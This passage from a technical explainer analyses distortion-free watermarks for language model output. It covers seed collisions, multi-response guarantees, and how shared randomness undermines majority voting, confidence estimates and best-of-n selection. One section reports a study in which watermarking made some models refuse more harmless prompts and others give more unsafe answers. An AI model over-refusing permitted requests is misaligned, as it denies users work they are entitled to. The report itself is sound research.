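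Sander and colleagues also compared TextSeal with and without masking on five benchmarks, using five keys for each version. Average accuracy hardly changed. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, it was 97.6% without masking and 97.8% with it. But masking reduced the standard deviation across keys from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7 on HumanEval, and from 1.6 to 0.6 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. We would expect this if collisions make results depend more on the key. Five keys are too few to be sure, though, and on MBPP, another coding benchmark, the spread was slightly larger with masking.

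The effect of a repeated window depends on the type of text. Code repeats often, but much of the repetition is boilerplate in which the next token is nearly certain, so the watermark has little to distort. Lists, tables and forms are more vulnerable because fixed wording often comes just before an open choice. A label such as "Approved (yes or no):" can fill a window of three or four tokens on its own.

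Suppose a model fills in 20 records with this label and gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 each time. With ordinary sampling, the software approves six records on average, and usually between four and eight. With Gumbel-max without masking, it approves all 20 under 30% of keys and none under the other 70%, so the average is still six. If the probabilities differ between records, the shared random numbers act as a single cut-off, and the software approves every record whose probability of "yes" is above it. TextSeal's second key weakens this link but does not remove it. At its default setting, two 50/50 choices after the same window would still agree 91% of the time. A benchmark that checks one final answer per problem would not reveal this pattern.

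The rarity of repeats is a weak reason to leave masking off. When repeats are rare, masking affects few tokens and has almost no downside, and the guarantee depends on it when they are common. Dathathri and colleagues applied masking to both SynthID-Text and the Gumbel-max watermark they compared it with, so their quality results describe versions that have the per-response guarantee.

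## The limits of the guarantee for many responses under one key

The record of used windows usually resets with each response, while the key stays the same, so seeds from one response can recur in the next. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to regenerate an answer. If the first window is the same as before, Gumbel-max sampling picks the same first token, which makes the second window the same too, and so on. *SOLO* proves that, when windows consist of response tokens, all responses to a prompt stay identical until a window repeats within the response and masking introduces true randomness. Wu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user rejects a response and gets the same text back.

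The per-response guarantee allows responses generated under one key to be correlated, because it only requires that each response, taken on its own and averaged over keys, have the same probability as it would under the original model. In the random-bit service that Hu and colleagues describe, every customer gets a fair bit, but all customers get the same one.

### The multi-response guarantee and its names

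The multi-response guarantee excludes such links between responses. For two requests with the same prompt x, it requires

E_k[P(y, y′ | x, k)] = p(y | x) × p(y′ | x), for all responses y and y′,

where P(y, y′ | x, k) is the probability that the software answers the first request with y and the second with y′ under key k. For K responses, the right-hand side has K factors. Averaged over keys, the responses must be distributed like K independent draws from the model. If the model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, two independent answers agree half the time. Under Gumbel-max with a shared seed they always agree, so the guarantee fails.

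Each group of researchers has its own names for the three levels.

| Guarantee | Dathathri and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | *SOLO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | Single-token non-distortion | Step-wise distortion-free | Unbiased reweighting | Unbiased decoder |
| Per-response | Single-sequence non-distortion | Weakly distortion-free | One-shot-undetectable | Per-response distortion-free |
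| Multi-response | K-sequence non-distortion | Strongly distortion-free | n-shot-undetectable | K-sample distortion-free |

In the last row, Wu and colleagues require the equality for any number of responses, while Hu and colleagues and Dathathri and colleagues define it for a particular number. Whether a watermark can have the guarantee depends largely on this difference.

The word "undetectable" has a second meaning in cryptography. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses it for a watermark that no efficient program can notice without the key, however many responses the program collects. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues) calls essentially the same property "distortion-free", because its watermark is meant to be detectable by the public. Readers therefore have to check how a paper defines either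 word.

The multi-response guarantee is unnecessary for some purposes. Hu and colleagues point out that the per-response guarantee preserves the expected value of any score computed from a single response, such as the accuracy of a translation. A user might notice the watermark by comparing several responses, but the average quality would be unchanged. However, this average is taken over keys. A provider with one key could get better translations of some sentences and worse translations of others, and asking again would not even out the difference.

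### Why seeds collide and what follows

A provider could avoid shared seeds by using a new key for every response. Wu and colleagues reject this option because the detector doesn't know which key produced a text, so it has to try them all. Suppose a test with one key wrongly flags an unwatermarked text with probability α. If the tests are independent, at least one of M keys flags it with probability

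1 − (1 − α)^M.

At α = 1%, ten keys give a false-positive rate of 9.6%, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand give almost 100%.

This theorem keeps the threshold fixed, but a provider can raise it. To hold the overall false-positive rate at 1% with a million keys, α must be about one in 100 million, which moves the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to 5.6. The signal grows with the square root of the text's length, so catching half of all watermarked texts would take about six times as much text, a large increase but not a prohibitive one. Computation is probably the tighter limit, since a provider with a separate key for each of a trillion responses would have to run a trillion tests on every text. Keys are therefore scarce in practice, though this doesn't follow from the false-positive formula alone.

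With few keys, seeds eventually repeat. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 different four-token windows. Even if every window were equally likely, the first collisions would come after roughly 10^10 tokens, or 25 million responses of 400 tokens, by the birthday paradox. Real text collides much sooner because common phrases recur, and two requests with the same prompt can collide at the first token.

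Wu and colleagues then prove that a watermark whose seeds collide can have the multi-response guarantee only if it has no signal. Take a prompt with a one-token answer. Let p be the model's probability for some token, and F its probability under a given key. If two responses share a seed, both consist of this token with probability F². The multi-response guarantee requires the average of F² over keys to be p², and the per-token guarantee requires the average of F to be p. The variance of F is then

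E[F²] − (E[F])² = p² − p² = 0.

With zero variance, F equals p for every key. This holds for every token and every distribution, so there is no watermark signal to detect.

In the weather example from China Science Daily, the probability of "warm" is 70% or 30%, depending on the key. Two responses under the same key are therefore both "warm" with probability 0.49 or 0.09, which averages to 0.29. Two independent draws would both be "warm" with probability 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of F, the probability of "warm" under a given key. For Gumbel-max, F is either 0 or 1, so the probability of two "warm" answers rises to 0.5.

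Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) prove a matching theorem directly for a fixed key in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*. They show that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when a user repeats the same prompt without limit.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The variance argument applies only if the software uses the same seed twice. A more general argument covers any design, including one that remembers earlier responses. For a given key, the detector flags a set of texts, the key's detection region. Suppose the software could produce unlimited responses to one prompt under this key, distributed exactly like independent draws from the model. As the responses accumulate, each text's share of them approaches its probability under the model. The share inside the detection region therefore approaches the region's total probability under the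 model.

If the detector catches 95% of these responses, the region must hold 95% of the model's probability. The detector would then also flag 95% of the same model's unwatermarked responses, so it would not be detecting the key, though it might recognise the model's usual answers to this prompt.

Christ and colleagues prove a version that includes a method for telling the watermarked model from the original. An observer collects responses from both models, runs the detector on both sets with every possible key, and looks for a key under which the detector flags many texts in one set and few in the other. The number of responses needed grows only polynomially with the length of the key, but the number of keys to try grows exponentially. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

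So no useful watermark can be exact for unlimited responses, but the proof allows two weaker guarantees. A provider can promise exactness for a limited number of responses, or promise that nobody with realistic computing power will notice a difference. Wu and colleagues allow for such designs, acknowledging that their result might not apply to a new way of choosing seeds with an unlimited supply.

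### Exactness for a limited number of responses

Hu and colleagues obtain the first kind of promise by extending masking across responses. Their algorithm accepts an initial history of used windows, which the software can carry from one response to the next. When a window is already in the history, the algorithm samples the next token with true randomness. No seed then influences more than one token, so the proof for a single response also holds for the whole group.

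*SOLO* restates the result for one request with K responses and adds a condition for software that writes them in parallel. If two responses reach the same new window at the same moment, the software must choose which one uses it by a rule that does not depend on the pseudorandom numbers involved, such as a fixed order.

Dathathri and colleagues define the same kind of masking with a history that covers the last K responses. A larger K protects larger groups of responses but leaves more positions unmarked. Their version also allows an unlimited history. This is consistent with the impossibility result because fewer windows are new as the history grows, so later responses carry less and less of the watermark.

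Dathathri and colleagues set K to 1 for most of their experiments and acknowledge that this somewhat reduces the diversity between responses. According to *SOLO*, the deployed configurations of distortion-free watermarks guarantee only the K = 1 case. A user who compares several answers therefore has no guarantee about how they relate to one another.

Christ and colleagues mention another exact method, in which the provider stores a very long list of truly random values and uses each one only once. The guarantee ends when the list runs out. Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend a shorter list of 256 elements. If the software reuses this list with Gumbel-max sampling, only the random starting place varies between responses to a prompt, so the model can give at most 256 different answers to that prompt under one key. Answers that start at the same place are identical, and the chance that at least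 two of 20 answers do so is about 53%.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) analyses the general trade-off for stored randomness. Storing more values makes the text more varied, but the detector has to search through all of them. For the detector to finish in a reasonable time, the store must be so small that an observer can also notice the repetition in a reasonable time.

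### Undetectability against limited computing power

Cryptographers routinely accept codes that an attacker with unlimited time could break, as long as no realistic attacker can. Christ and colleagues apply the same standard to watermarks. In their definition, an observer can send any prompts to the original model and to a second system, choosing each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient program in the observer's position can tell whether the second system is watermarked, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter λ, which sets how hard the key is to break and is often 128 or more.

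This guarantee fits real use much better than the per-response guarantee does, because the provider draws the key once and then answers every query with it. Any efficiently computable quality measure must also give nearly the same result with and without the watermark, since otherwise it could be used to detect the watermark. This includes measures of diversity and agreement across many responses.

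Christ and colleagues achieve this with the method described earlier, in which an unmarked opening passage seeds the rest of the response. The software adds up −log₂ of the probability of each token it writes, and starts the watermark when the total reaches λ bits. The chance that a new response repeats the opening of any of t earlier ones is then at most t/2^λ. At λ = 128, the chance of any repeated opening among a trillion responses is below one in 10^14. Wu and colleagues list this scheme among those that lack the multi-response guarantee, which is correct if the guarantee must be exact. But they classify it as position-based, which leaves out the opening that makes collisions negligible.

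The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do, so the scheme requires no assumptions beyond those already needed for the other keyed watermarks.

The drawback is in detection. Alpaca-7B, with about one bit of entropy per token, would need about 128 tokens for the opening alone. The proof that the detector works then requires (4/ln 2) × λ × √L bits of entropy, where L is the length of the response after conversion to binary digits, at about 17 per token. A 400-token response would need roughly 61,000 bits of entropy but is only 6,800 binary digits long. Entropy grows in proportion to length and the requirement only with its square root, so a long enough text does qualify, but at one bit per token it would need about nine million tokens.

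These constants are loose, and a practical detector could work with much less entropy. Christ and colleagues call their entropy requirement suboptimal and describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits, or 768 at λ = 128. It regenerates the whole response until a keyed hash of the response begins with b zeros. The false-positive rate is 2^−b, so a rate just under 1% requires b = 7 and an average of up to 129 generations for each answer. This would take far too much computation for a chatbot, and changing a single character would normally destroy the mark.

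Watermarks are harder still to detect in excerpts. As *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) restates the theorem, an excerpt needs twice the entropy of a complete response of the same length. The detector has to try every possible seed passage with every possible endpoint of the marked text. For 400 tokens in binary form, that is about 50 billion combinations.

Some of the entropy requirement is unavoidable. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme often marks responses with at most t bits of entropy, an observer can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t, which is manageable when t is small. For example, anyone can ask a yes-or-no question a few thousand times, measure how often each answer comes up, and detect a watermark that favours one. Any undetectable scheme must therefore leave short, predictable answers unmarked. Their own scheme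 does so automatically because such answers never reach its entropy threshold.

Fairoze and colleagues instead assume that every block of a certain number of tokens contains enough entropy, and their proof of distortion-freeness depends on this. A predictable passage can therefore weaken the distortion-freeness guarantee, whereas in the scheme of Christ and colleagues it weakens only detection. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* proposes that ordinary watermarks use the key only when the preceding tokens had enough entropy. This makes the watermark harder to notice, but the method is a proof of concept and lacks the cryptographic guarantee.

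### Hiding the key in an error-correcting code

Seeds taken from the text also limit robustness. If a seed depends on the ℓ preceding binary digits, an edit to any of them destroys it, so the watermark survives only if fewer than about one digit in ℓ changes. A smaller ℓ tolerates more edits, but Christ and Gunn show that seeds begin to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples. If ℓ is small enough for the watermark to survive a constant rate of edits, a constant number of queries is enough to reveal correlations between responses.

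They avoid this conflict by not deriving seeds from the text. For each response, the software uses true randomness to create a new codeword, a string of binary digits with a hidden structure. Each digit of the codeword then influences the matching digit of the text. If the model gives a 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the software could always write 1 when the codeword has a 1, and write 1 with probability 0.4 when it has a 0. The average is 0.7, and the text becomes a noisy copy of the codeword.

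The hidden structure is a large set of small, secret groups of positions. In a codeword without noise, every group contains an even number of ones. The software flips some digits at random and the text adds further errors, so the groups don't always have an even count, but they still do more often than chance. In unrelated text, about half the groups have an even count. The detector knows the groups and checks whether clearly more than half are even. To an observer without the key, each codeword looks like fresh random digits, even after many responses. Wu and colleagues' collision argument does not apply, because two requests with the same prompt get different codewords.

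An observer could find very small groups by trying every combination of positions, while in very large groups a few errors would hide the pattern. Christ and Gunn therefore let the group size grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

This design needs stronger assumptions than one-way functions. The main one, learning parity with noise, is that noisy codewords from a random code look random even to someone who knows the code. Christ and Gunn need this to be true either against attackers with far more than polynomial time, or against polynomial-time attackers along with a second assumption called planted XOR. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the parameters in an earlier version of the paper. Christ and Gunn changed the parameters and kept their results, and also fixed a separate mistake in the proof that the detector works.

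Under these assumptions, the detector tolerates random substitutions in any constant fraction of the bits less than one half, if the text has enough entropy. It also tolerates random deletions if the text has few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended undetectable watermarks to tolerate a constant fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions that an adversary chooses. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) builds another undetectable scheme on a different assumption, that certain functions are hard to learn from noisy examples.

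### A hundred responses per prompt

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a shared key by generating 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the absolute difference between the average quality score of the 100 watermarked responses and that of 100 unwatermarked ones, then averaged these differences over all prompts. They compared two unwatermarked runs in the same way to get a baseline for sampling noise.

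The translation tests used BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The summarization tests used several scores, including perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

| Method | BLEU gap, translation | Perplexity gap, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two unwatermarked runs | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Permute-reweight | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Inverse transform | 5.54 | 1.78 |
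| Gumbel-max | 5.64 | 1.89 |
| Red-green, bonus of 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Red-green, bonus of 2 | 3.78 | 2.08 |

On translation, Gumbel-max has a larger gap than a strong red-green watermark, although only Gumbel-max preserves the model's probabilities on average. The larger gap doesn't mean that its translations are worse, because the gap uses an absolute value. Gains on some prompts can't cancel losses on others, so the gap also measures how much the result for each prompt depends on the key. When Wu and colleagues generated one response per prompt, the distortion-free watermarks showed no significant loss of quality, while the red-green watermark showed a significant loss as its bonus increased.

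The size of the Gumbel-max gap suggests that the 100 responses were nearly all copies of one another. Suppose the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of σ. The averages of two independent sets of 100 typically differ by σ√(2/100), or 0.14σ. If one set is 100 copies of a single response, its average is that response's score, and the typical difference rises to about σ. Assuming roughly normal scores, the gap should then be about seven times the baseline. For translation, the gap was 7.3 times the baseline with Gumbel-max and 7.2 times with inverse transform.

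By the same reasoning, 100 translations with permute-reweight were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The method's remaining true randomness preserves some of the variety, and Wu and colleagues' proposed beta-watermark adds more but weakens the signal. Wu, Cui and colleagues later turned the comparison into a benchmark score by subtracting the baseline.

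## What shared randomness does to voting, confidence estimates and best-of-n selection

Software often sends one prompt and requests several responses. The simplest reason is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which a program has the model solve a problem several times and keeps the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of ten independent responses is then right about 73% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

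Other programs use the votes to estimate confidence. If nine out of ten responses agree, the answer is probably right, and if they split four ways, the answer is probably unreliable. Some tools for detecting made-up facts work this way. One measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how evenly the responses are spread over the groups.

A third use is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n responses and a second program picks the best. The second program may be a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people would prefer. Selection can only help if the responses differ.

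Voting, confidence estimation and best-of-n selection all assume that the responses are independent draws from the model. The multi-response guarantee provides that independence, but deployed watermarks lack it. In *GumbelSoft*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues had treated the identical outputs of Gumbel-max sampling as a problem of diversity and user experience. *SOLO* measures the effect on programs that rely on differences between responses.

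### How a fixed phrase brings responses back together

Masking lets long responses diverge once a window repeats, and their different words then give them different random numbers, so long responses might seem to avoid the problem.

Many prompts tell the model to finish in a set form, such as "The answer is" followed by the result. If each word and the preceding full stop are one token, these tokens fill the watermark's four-token context window. Every response then receives the same random numbers when it gives its answer, regardless of the earlier text. *SOLO* calls this a template funnel. JSON, a format for passing data between programs, also creates funnels because the same punctuation and field name come before every answer.

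Masking within a response doesn't remove the funnel, since the phrase may occur only once in each response. Adding random text to the prompt doesn't remove it if the windows contain only response tokens, as in vLLM. Leaving the first few tokens unmarked doesn't remove it either, because those tokens are no longer in the window when the model reaches its answer.

A simulation in *SOLO* shows how abrupt the effect is. Each response had 12 random tokens, then a fixed phrase, then one of three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the weather example. The window was four tokens long. When the fixed phrase was three tokens long, two responses agreed about 39% of the time, compared with 38% for independent draws. When the phrase was four tokens long, they always agreed.

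In real responses, the earlier reasoning also affects the probabilities at the answer, so two responses can use the same random numbers and still give different answers. If the total variation distance between their answer distributions is d, Gumbel-max gives the same answer with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), which is 82% at d = 0.1. If the reasoning reached 42 in one response and 45 in the other, d is close to 1 and the answers will probably differ. A funnel should therefore do most harm when the answer is still undecided at the point where it is written, as in recalling a fact, and less when the reasoning has already determined it.

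### How much ten votes are worth

The loss depends on the probability that two responses receive the same random numbers at the answer. *SOLO* splits this probability into two factors, ρ and κ. ρ is the probability that the two windows match and that neither has appeared earlier in its own response. κ is the probability that matching windows produce the same numbers, which is 1 with a single fixed key.

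If the model gives answer a the probability π_a, two independent responses agree with probability Σπ_a². Shared numbers force agreement in a further share of cases:

P(agree) = Σπ_a² + ρκ(1 − Σπ_a²).

In the three-answer example, agreement rises from 0.38 to 0.69 when ρκ is 0.5, and to 1 when ρκ is 1.

The same quantity determines how reliable the vote is. Take one answer with probability π and count each response as 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if not. Each vote has variance π(1 − π), and any two votes have covariance ρκπ(1 − π). Among K responses there are K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Adding them and dividing by K² gives the variance of the answer's share of the vote:

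π(1 − π)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρκ].

The factor in square brackets is the penalty for sharing a key. When K = 10 and every answer collides under one key, it equals 1 + 9 = 10, which cancels the division by K, so ten votes give no more information than one. In the earlier example with a 60% chance of the right answer, all ten responses are right under 60% of keys and wrong under the other 40%. The average vote share for the right answer is still 60%, as the per-response guarantee requires, but the majority is right only 60% of the time instead of 73%.

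Partial sharing also substantially reduces the effective number of votes. Dividing K by the factor gives the equivalent number of independent votes, which for ten responses is 5.3 when ρκ is 0.1 and 1.8 when it is 0.5. Drawing more responses doesn't help much, because this number can never exceed 1/ρκ, which is only 2 when ρκ is 0.5.

The formulas assume that all responses have the same answer probabilities and that nothing else links them. These assumptions fit short factual answers better than long calculations.

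### Ten responses from vLLM

The main experiment in *SOLO* used the unmodified watermark built into vLLM 0.30. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is open and has about seven billion parameters. It answered 600 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, ten times each at temperature 1. The researchers repeated every run with three different keys.

By default, the software uses Gumbel-max with windows of four response tokens and masks any window that repeats within a response. A stricter mode, "all", also masks windows that overlap the prompt or occur in it. vLLM computes the random numbers with Philox, a fast generator with a 64-bit key. A cryptographic PRF would be harder to break but would cause the same collisions.

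The researchers recorded how often all ten responses were identical and how often the majority answer was correct. They also tested whether a larger majority meant a more reliable answer, using AUROC, the probability that a question the majority got right had a larger majority than one it got wrong, with ties counting half. A score of 100% means the size of the majority perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 50% is no better than guessing.

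Each cell in the table gives the result without a watermark, then in the default mode, then in the "all" mode. All figures are percentages.

| Task and format | Ten identical responses | Majority correct | AUROC of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36 / 100 / 36 | 57.1 / 54.7 / 57.2 | 83 / 50 / 83 |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2 / 88 / 20 | 63.5 / 59.4 / 60.2 | 87 / 52 / 78 |
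| TriviaQA, JSON | 0 / 99 / 91 | 59.3 / 54.4 / 54.2 | 85 / 50 / 52 |
| GSM8K, plain | 0 / 8 / 1 | 92.8 / 90.7 / 92.8 | 89 / 82 / 87 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0 / 23 / 3 | 92.8 / 88.3 / 88.7 | 91 / 76 / 85 |

The 100% in the first row is rounded from 99.9%. With the default watermark, almost every short trivia question got ten copies of one answer. The majority answer was correct a little less often, and the vote counts gave almost no information about confidence, because wrong answers usually got all ten votes too. A program that used disagreement to detect uncertainty would have treated the model's guesses as certainties.

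The "all" mode repairs the short answers mainly by leaving them almost unmarked. The first four windows overlap the prompt, so the software samples the first four tokens with true randomness, and many of these answers are hardly longer than that. The mode helps very little on trivia questions answered in JSON. A JSON response opens with fixed punctuation and a field name, so the truly random draws fall mostly on tokens that were already certain, and the watermark then starts from the same window in nearly every response.

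The loss is smaller in mathematics, as expected from the argument about settled answers. The default watermark still reduced majority-vote accuracy in JSON from 92.8% to 88.3%, which means about 60% more wrong answers. The "all" mode recovered only 0.4 points of this, even though it almost eliminated identical responses. Counting exact copies therefore misses much of the problem, because responses can differ in wording and still share the random numbers that decide the answer.

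Two other remedies helped only partly. Adding a random string to each prompt raised the AUROC for short trivia answers from 50% to 62%, still far below 83%. The dual-key method of Sander and colleagues, which vLLM also includes, raised the AUROC to 69% at the default setting.

Longer windows make funnels rarer, but responses often share phrases that no template requires. In a further test with the "all" mode, the answer followed a one-token marker, too short to fill a window. The watermark still inflated agreement. The share of the gap between independent and perfect agreement that it closed, ρκ, was an estimated 44% with two-token windows, 28% with four and 9% with eight. *SOLO* attributes this to the reasoning, where responses had already stated their answers after similar phrases. When the marker was long enough to fill the eight-token window, the inflation roughly doubled.

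### Does this affect other models and watermarks?

The short-answer result also holds for Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, not just Qwen. Ministral gave ten identical answers to 99.6% of the questions with vLLM's default watermark and to 5% without it. The watermark also lowered its AUROC from 87% to 50%. This is expected, because a short answer rarely contains the repeated window that would let the responses diverge.

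*SOLO* then compared several watermarks on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and added MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. These tests used the researchers' own sampling software, which included a 30-layer tournament based on SynthID-Text. The table shows the average changes on TriviaQA relative to unwatermarked sampling. The last column gives the result of applying the variance formula to the measured inflation.

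| Watermark | Agreement inflation | Majority accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | Ten votes are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, fixed key | 85% | −6.1 points | −27.8 points | 1.2 votes |
| Gumbel-max, first four tokens random | 61% | −4.9 points | −17.1 points | 1.5 votes |
| SynthID-Text | 44% | −3.7 points | −9.2 points | 2.0 votes |

Without a watermark, majority voting over ten responses raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.5 points on average compared with a single response. Using a fixed Gumbel-max key lowered that accuracy by 6.1 points, eliminating the benefit of voting. The extra 0.6 points may come from the particular keys used, since the per-response guarantee keeps the accuracy of a single response unchanged on average across keys.

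The SynthID-Text result is more relevant for Gemini and Claude. Tournament sampling keeps some true randomness, and on trivia questions with reasoning, only 27% of requests gave ten identical responses, compared with 67% for the fixed Gumbel-max key. But the responses that diverged still converged at the funnel. The researchers counted a watermark as acceptable if it kept losses in majority accuracy and AUROC within set limits. SynthID-Text did so on only one of 26 combinations of model, task and format, the same number as fixed-key Gumbel-max.

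These results come from a reimplementation on open models and don't show how either chatbot behaves. The outcome would be different if a provider changed the key between responses or kept a record of windows across a request. The tests also covered only question answering and mathematics, with at most ten responses at temperature 1. At lower temperatures, responses would already disagree less, so there would be less disagreement to lose. The researchers didn't test larger models or code generation, where programs often run several candidate solutions and keep one that works.

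The choice of formats probably makes the average effect larger than it would be in open-ended writing. Funnels are most likely in short answers and JSON, and *SOLO* introduces a remedy designed for them. But these formats are also common wherever a program has to read and count the answers, so they are a fair test of such applications.

### What selection can still gain

The accuracy of best-of-n selection can't exceed coverage, the share of questions for which at least one response is correct, because a selector can't choose an answer that the model never wrote. In the tests on five models, coverage over ten responses fell by up to 21.9 percentage points with a fixed Gumbel-max key and up to 11.9 points with SynthID-Text, both on trivia questions with Olmo-3-7B.

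Shared randomness reduces the benefit of selection by a reward model in the same way. Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The better of two independent responses then scores, on average, σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean. If the two responses are copies, selection gains nothing. If they are copies with probability c, independently of their quality, the expected gain falls to (1 − c) × 0.56σ.

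Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to use selection to repair a different kind of damage. They had found that watermarking changed how often models refused requests and how truthful their answers were. Their main tests ran Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-8B at temperature 1, each with a red-green watermark and with Gumbel-max. They used 3,819 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and 680 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. GPT-4o-mini rated truthfulness on a separate benchmark.

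Truthfulness scores fell for all four models, more with the red-green watermark than with Gumbel-max. The effect on refusals varied by model. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless prompts rose by a reported 14.2% with red-green and 43.5% with Gumbel-max. It also gave fewer unsafe answers, which Verma and colleagues attribute to general caution rather than better recognition of harm. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless prompts fell by a reported 7.0% and 9.1%, respectively, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. For LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B, refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed, but unsafe answers became more common.

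Watermarking also affected larger models. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with either watermark, and Qwen2.5-14B's answers became more cautious with the red-green one. Truthfulness dropped substantially for Mistral-Small-24B but stayed close to the baseline for the other two.

### Why a distortion-free watermark might change refusals

An average shift in refusals is unsurprising with a red-green watermark, but the Gumbel-max results are harder to explain. With the per-response guarantee, the refusal rate averaged over keys must equal the model's own. Verma and colleagues argue that the watermark constrains the randomness and so changes how each response develops. This can explain a change in the refusal rate under a particular key, but not a change in the average over keys.

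Two other explanations are consistent with the proof. First, the description of their Gumbel-max rule includes no masking, so repeated windows could have distorted the longer responses. Second, the results may depend on the key. Chat software usually places the same marker before every answer, so the first window can be the same for every prompt. The same random numbers then help choose the first word of every answer, and a first word such as "Sure" or "Sorry" can largely decide whether a refusal follows.

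The variance formula can be applied to prompts instead of repeated responses to estimate how much this could matter. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of that rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. If a shared key gives the outcomes an average correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 679 × 0.05, or about 35, and the standard error rises to about 8 points. A single key could then make one model refuse noticeably more often and another less often, even though the average over keys would not change.

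Testing many keys would show whether this is the cause, but the paper doesn't report how many keys it used or give margins of error for the changes in refusals. The study is therefore weak evidence that Gumbel-max makes models less safe in general. It is better evidence that refusals can shift under a fixed key, which would still matter to users.

### What best-of-n recovered

To repair the damage, Verma and colleagues generated two or four watermarked responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This worked without modification for the red-green watermark. Gumbel-max produced identical candidates, so they replaced its final step with a random draw, which gives up the per-token guarantee. Their best-of-n results for "Gumbel" are therefore for a different watermark from the one that caused the original shifts.

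With four candidates, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked baseline for all four main models. Unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals also generally fell, and two candidates were enough for much of the improvement. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini refused slightly more harmless prompts with the red-green watermark. The three larger models also recovered with four candidates. Picking the candidate with the lowest perplexity, a measure of fluency, did not reliably improve safety or truthfulness, so the gain came from the reward model's preferences and not just from having more candidates.

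These comparisons use a single unwatermarked response as the baseline. An unwatermarked model would also improve if a reward model chose the best of its four responses, and by a similar amount if its rewards vary as much as the watermarked model's. Best-of-n selection therefore offsets the loss but doesn't show that the watermark is harmless. An application that already uses best-of-n would still do worse with the watermark than without it. Selection also at least doubles the computation needed to generate each answer.

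## Methods for restoring diversity and what they cost in detection

Voting, confidence estimates and best-of-n selection work properly only if responses vary as much as independent samples from the unwatermarked model. A provider can restore some or all of that variety in three ways, each of which makes detection harder. It can mix true randomness into each token choice, which weakens the signal in every token. It can use more than one key, which requires the detector to run more tests. It can also record the context windows used across responses and leave a token unmarked when its window repeats, which gives the detector fewer marked tokens.

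### The beta-watermark

The beta-watermark of Wu and colleagues is a milder form of permute-reweight, which shuffles the tokens along a line, discards the left half and doubles the right half. The beta-watermark instead reduces the left half's total probability from one half to β and raises the right half's to 1 − β. Setting β to 0 gives permute-reweight, and setting it to 0.5 gives the unwatermarked model.

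In the weather example with β = 0.2, if "overcast" fills the left half, the probabilities become 0.2 for "overcast", 0.48 for "grey" and 0.32 for "damp". The reverse order gives 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, and the two cases average to the model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With masking inside each response, the method has the per-response guarantee but not the multi-response guarantee.

By definition, the difference between a token's fixed-key probability and its model probability is multiplied by 1 − 2β, and so is the detector's signal. The extra agreement between two responses depends on the square of these differences, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2β)². At β = 0.2, the signal falls to 60% and the extra agreement to 36% of their original values. Since the signal grows with the square root of the text's length, the detector needs about 2.8 times as much text to make up the loss.

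The experiment with 100 translations per prompt fits this calculation well. With permute-reweight, the 100 translations were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The formula predicts 47 at β = 0.2 and 67 at β = 0.3, and the BLEU gaps that Wu and colleagues measured (0.95 and 0.86) correspond to about 50 and 66. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 94.7% with permute-reweight to 71.1% at β = 0.2 and 40.7% at β = 0.3. Wu and colleagues also introduced a detector that scores each token by its place in the shuffled order. It needs only the key and the text, while the original permute-reweight detector needed the prompt and the model's probabilities.

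### Two keys chosen at random

TextSeal, the watermark that Sander and colleagues built at Meta, keeps Gumbel-max sampling but has two keys. Before each token, the software uses true randomness to pick the second key with probability λ and the first with probability 1 − λ. Two responses that reach the same window get the same random numbers only if they pick the same key, which happens with probability

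κ = λ² + (1 − λ)².

*SOLO* points out that this is 82% at the default λ of 0.1 and never falls below 50%. If every answer follows a shared window, ten votes therefore count as about 1.2 independent votes at λ = 0.1 and 1.8 at λ = 0.5.

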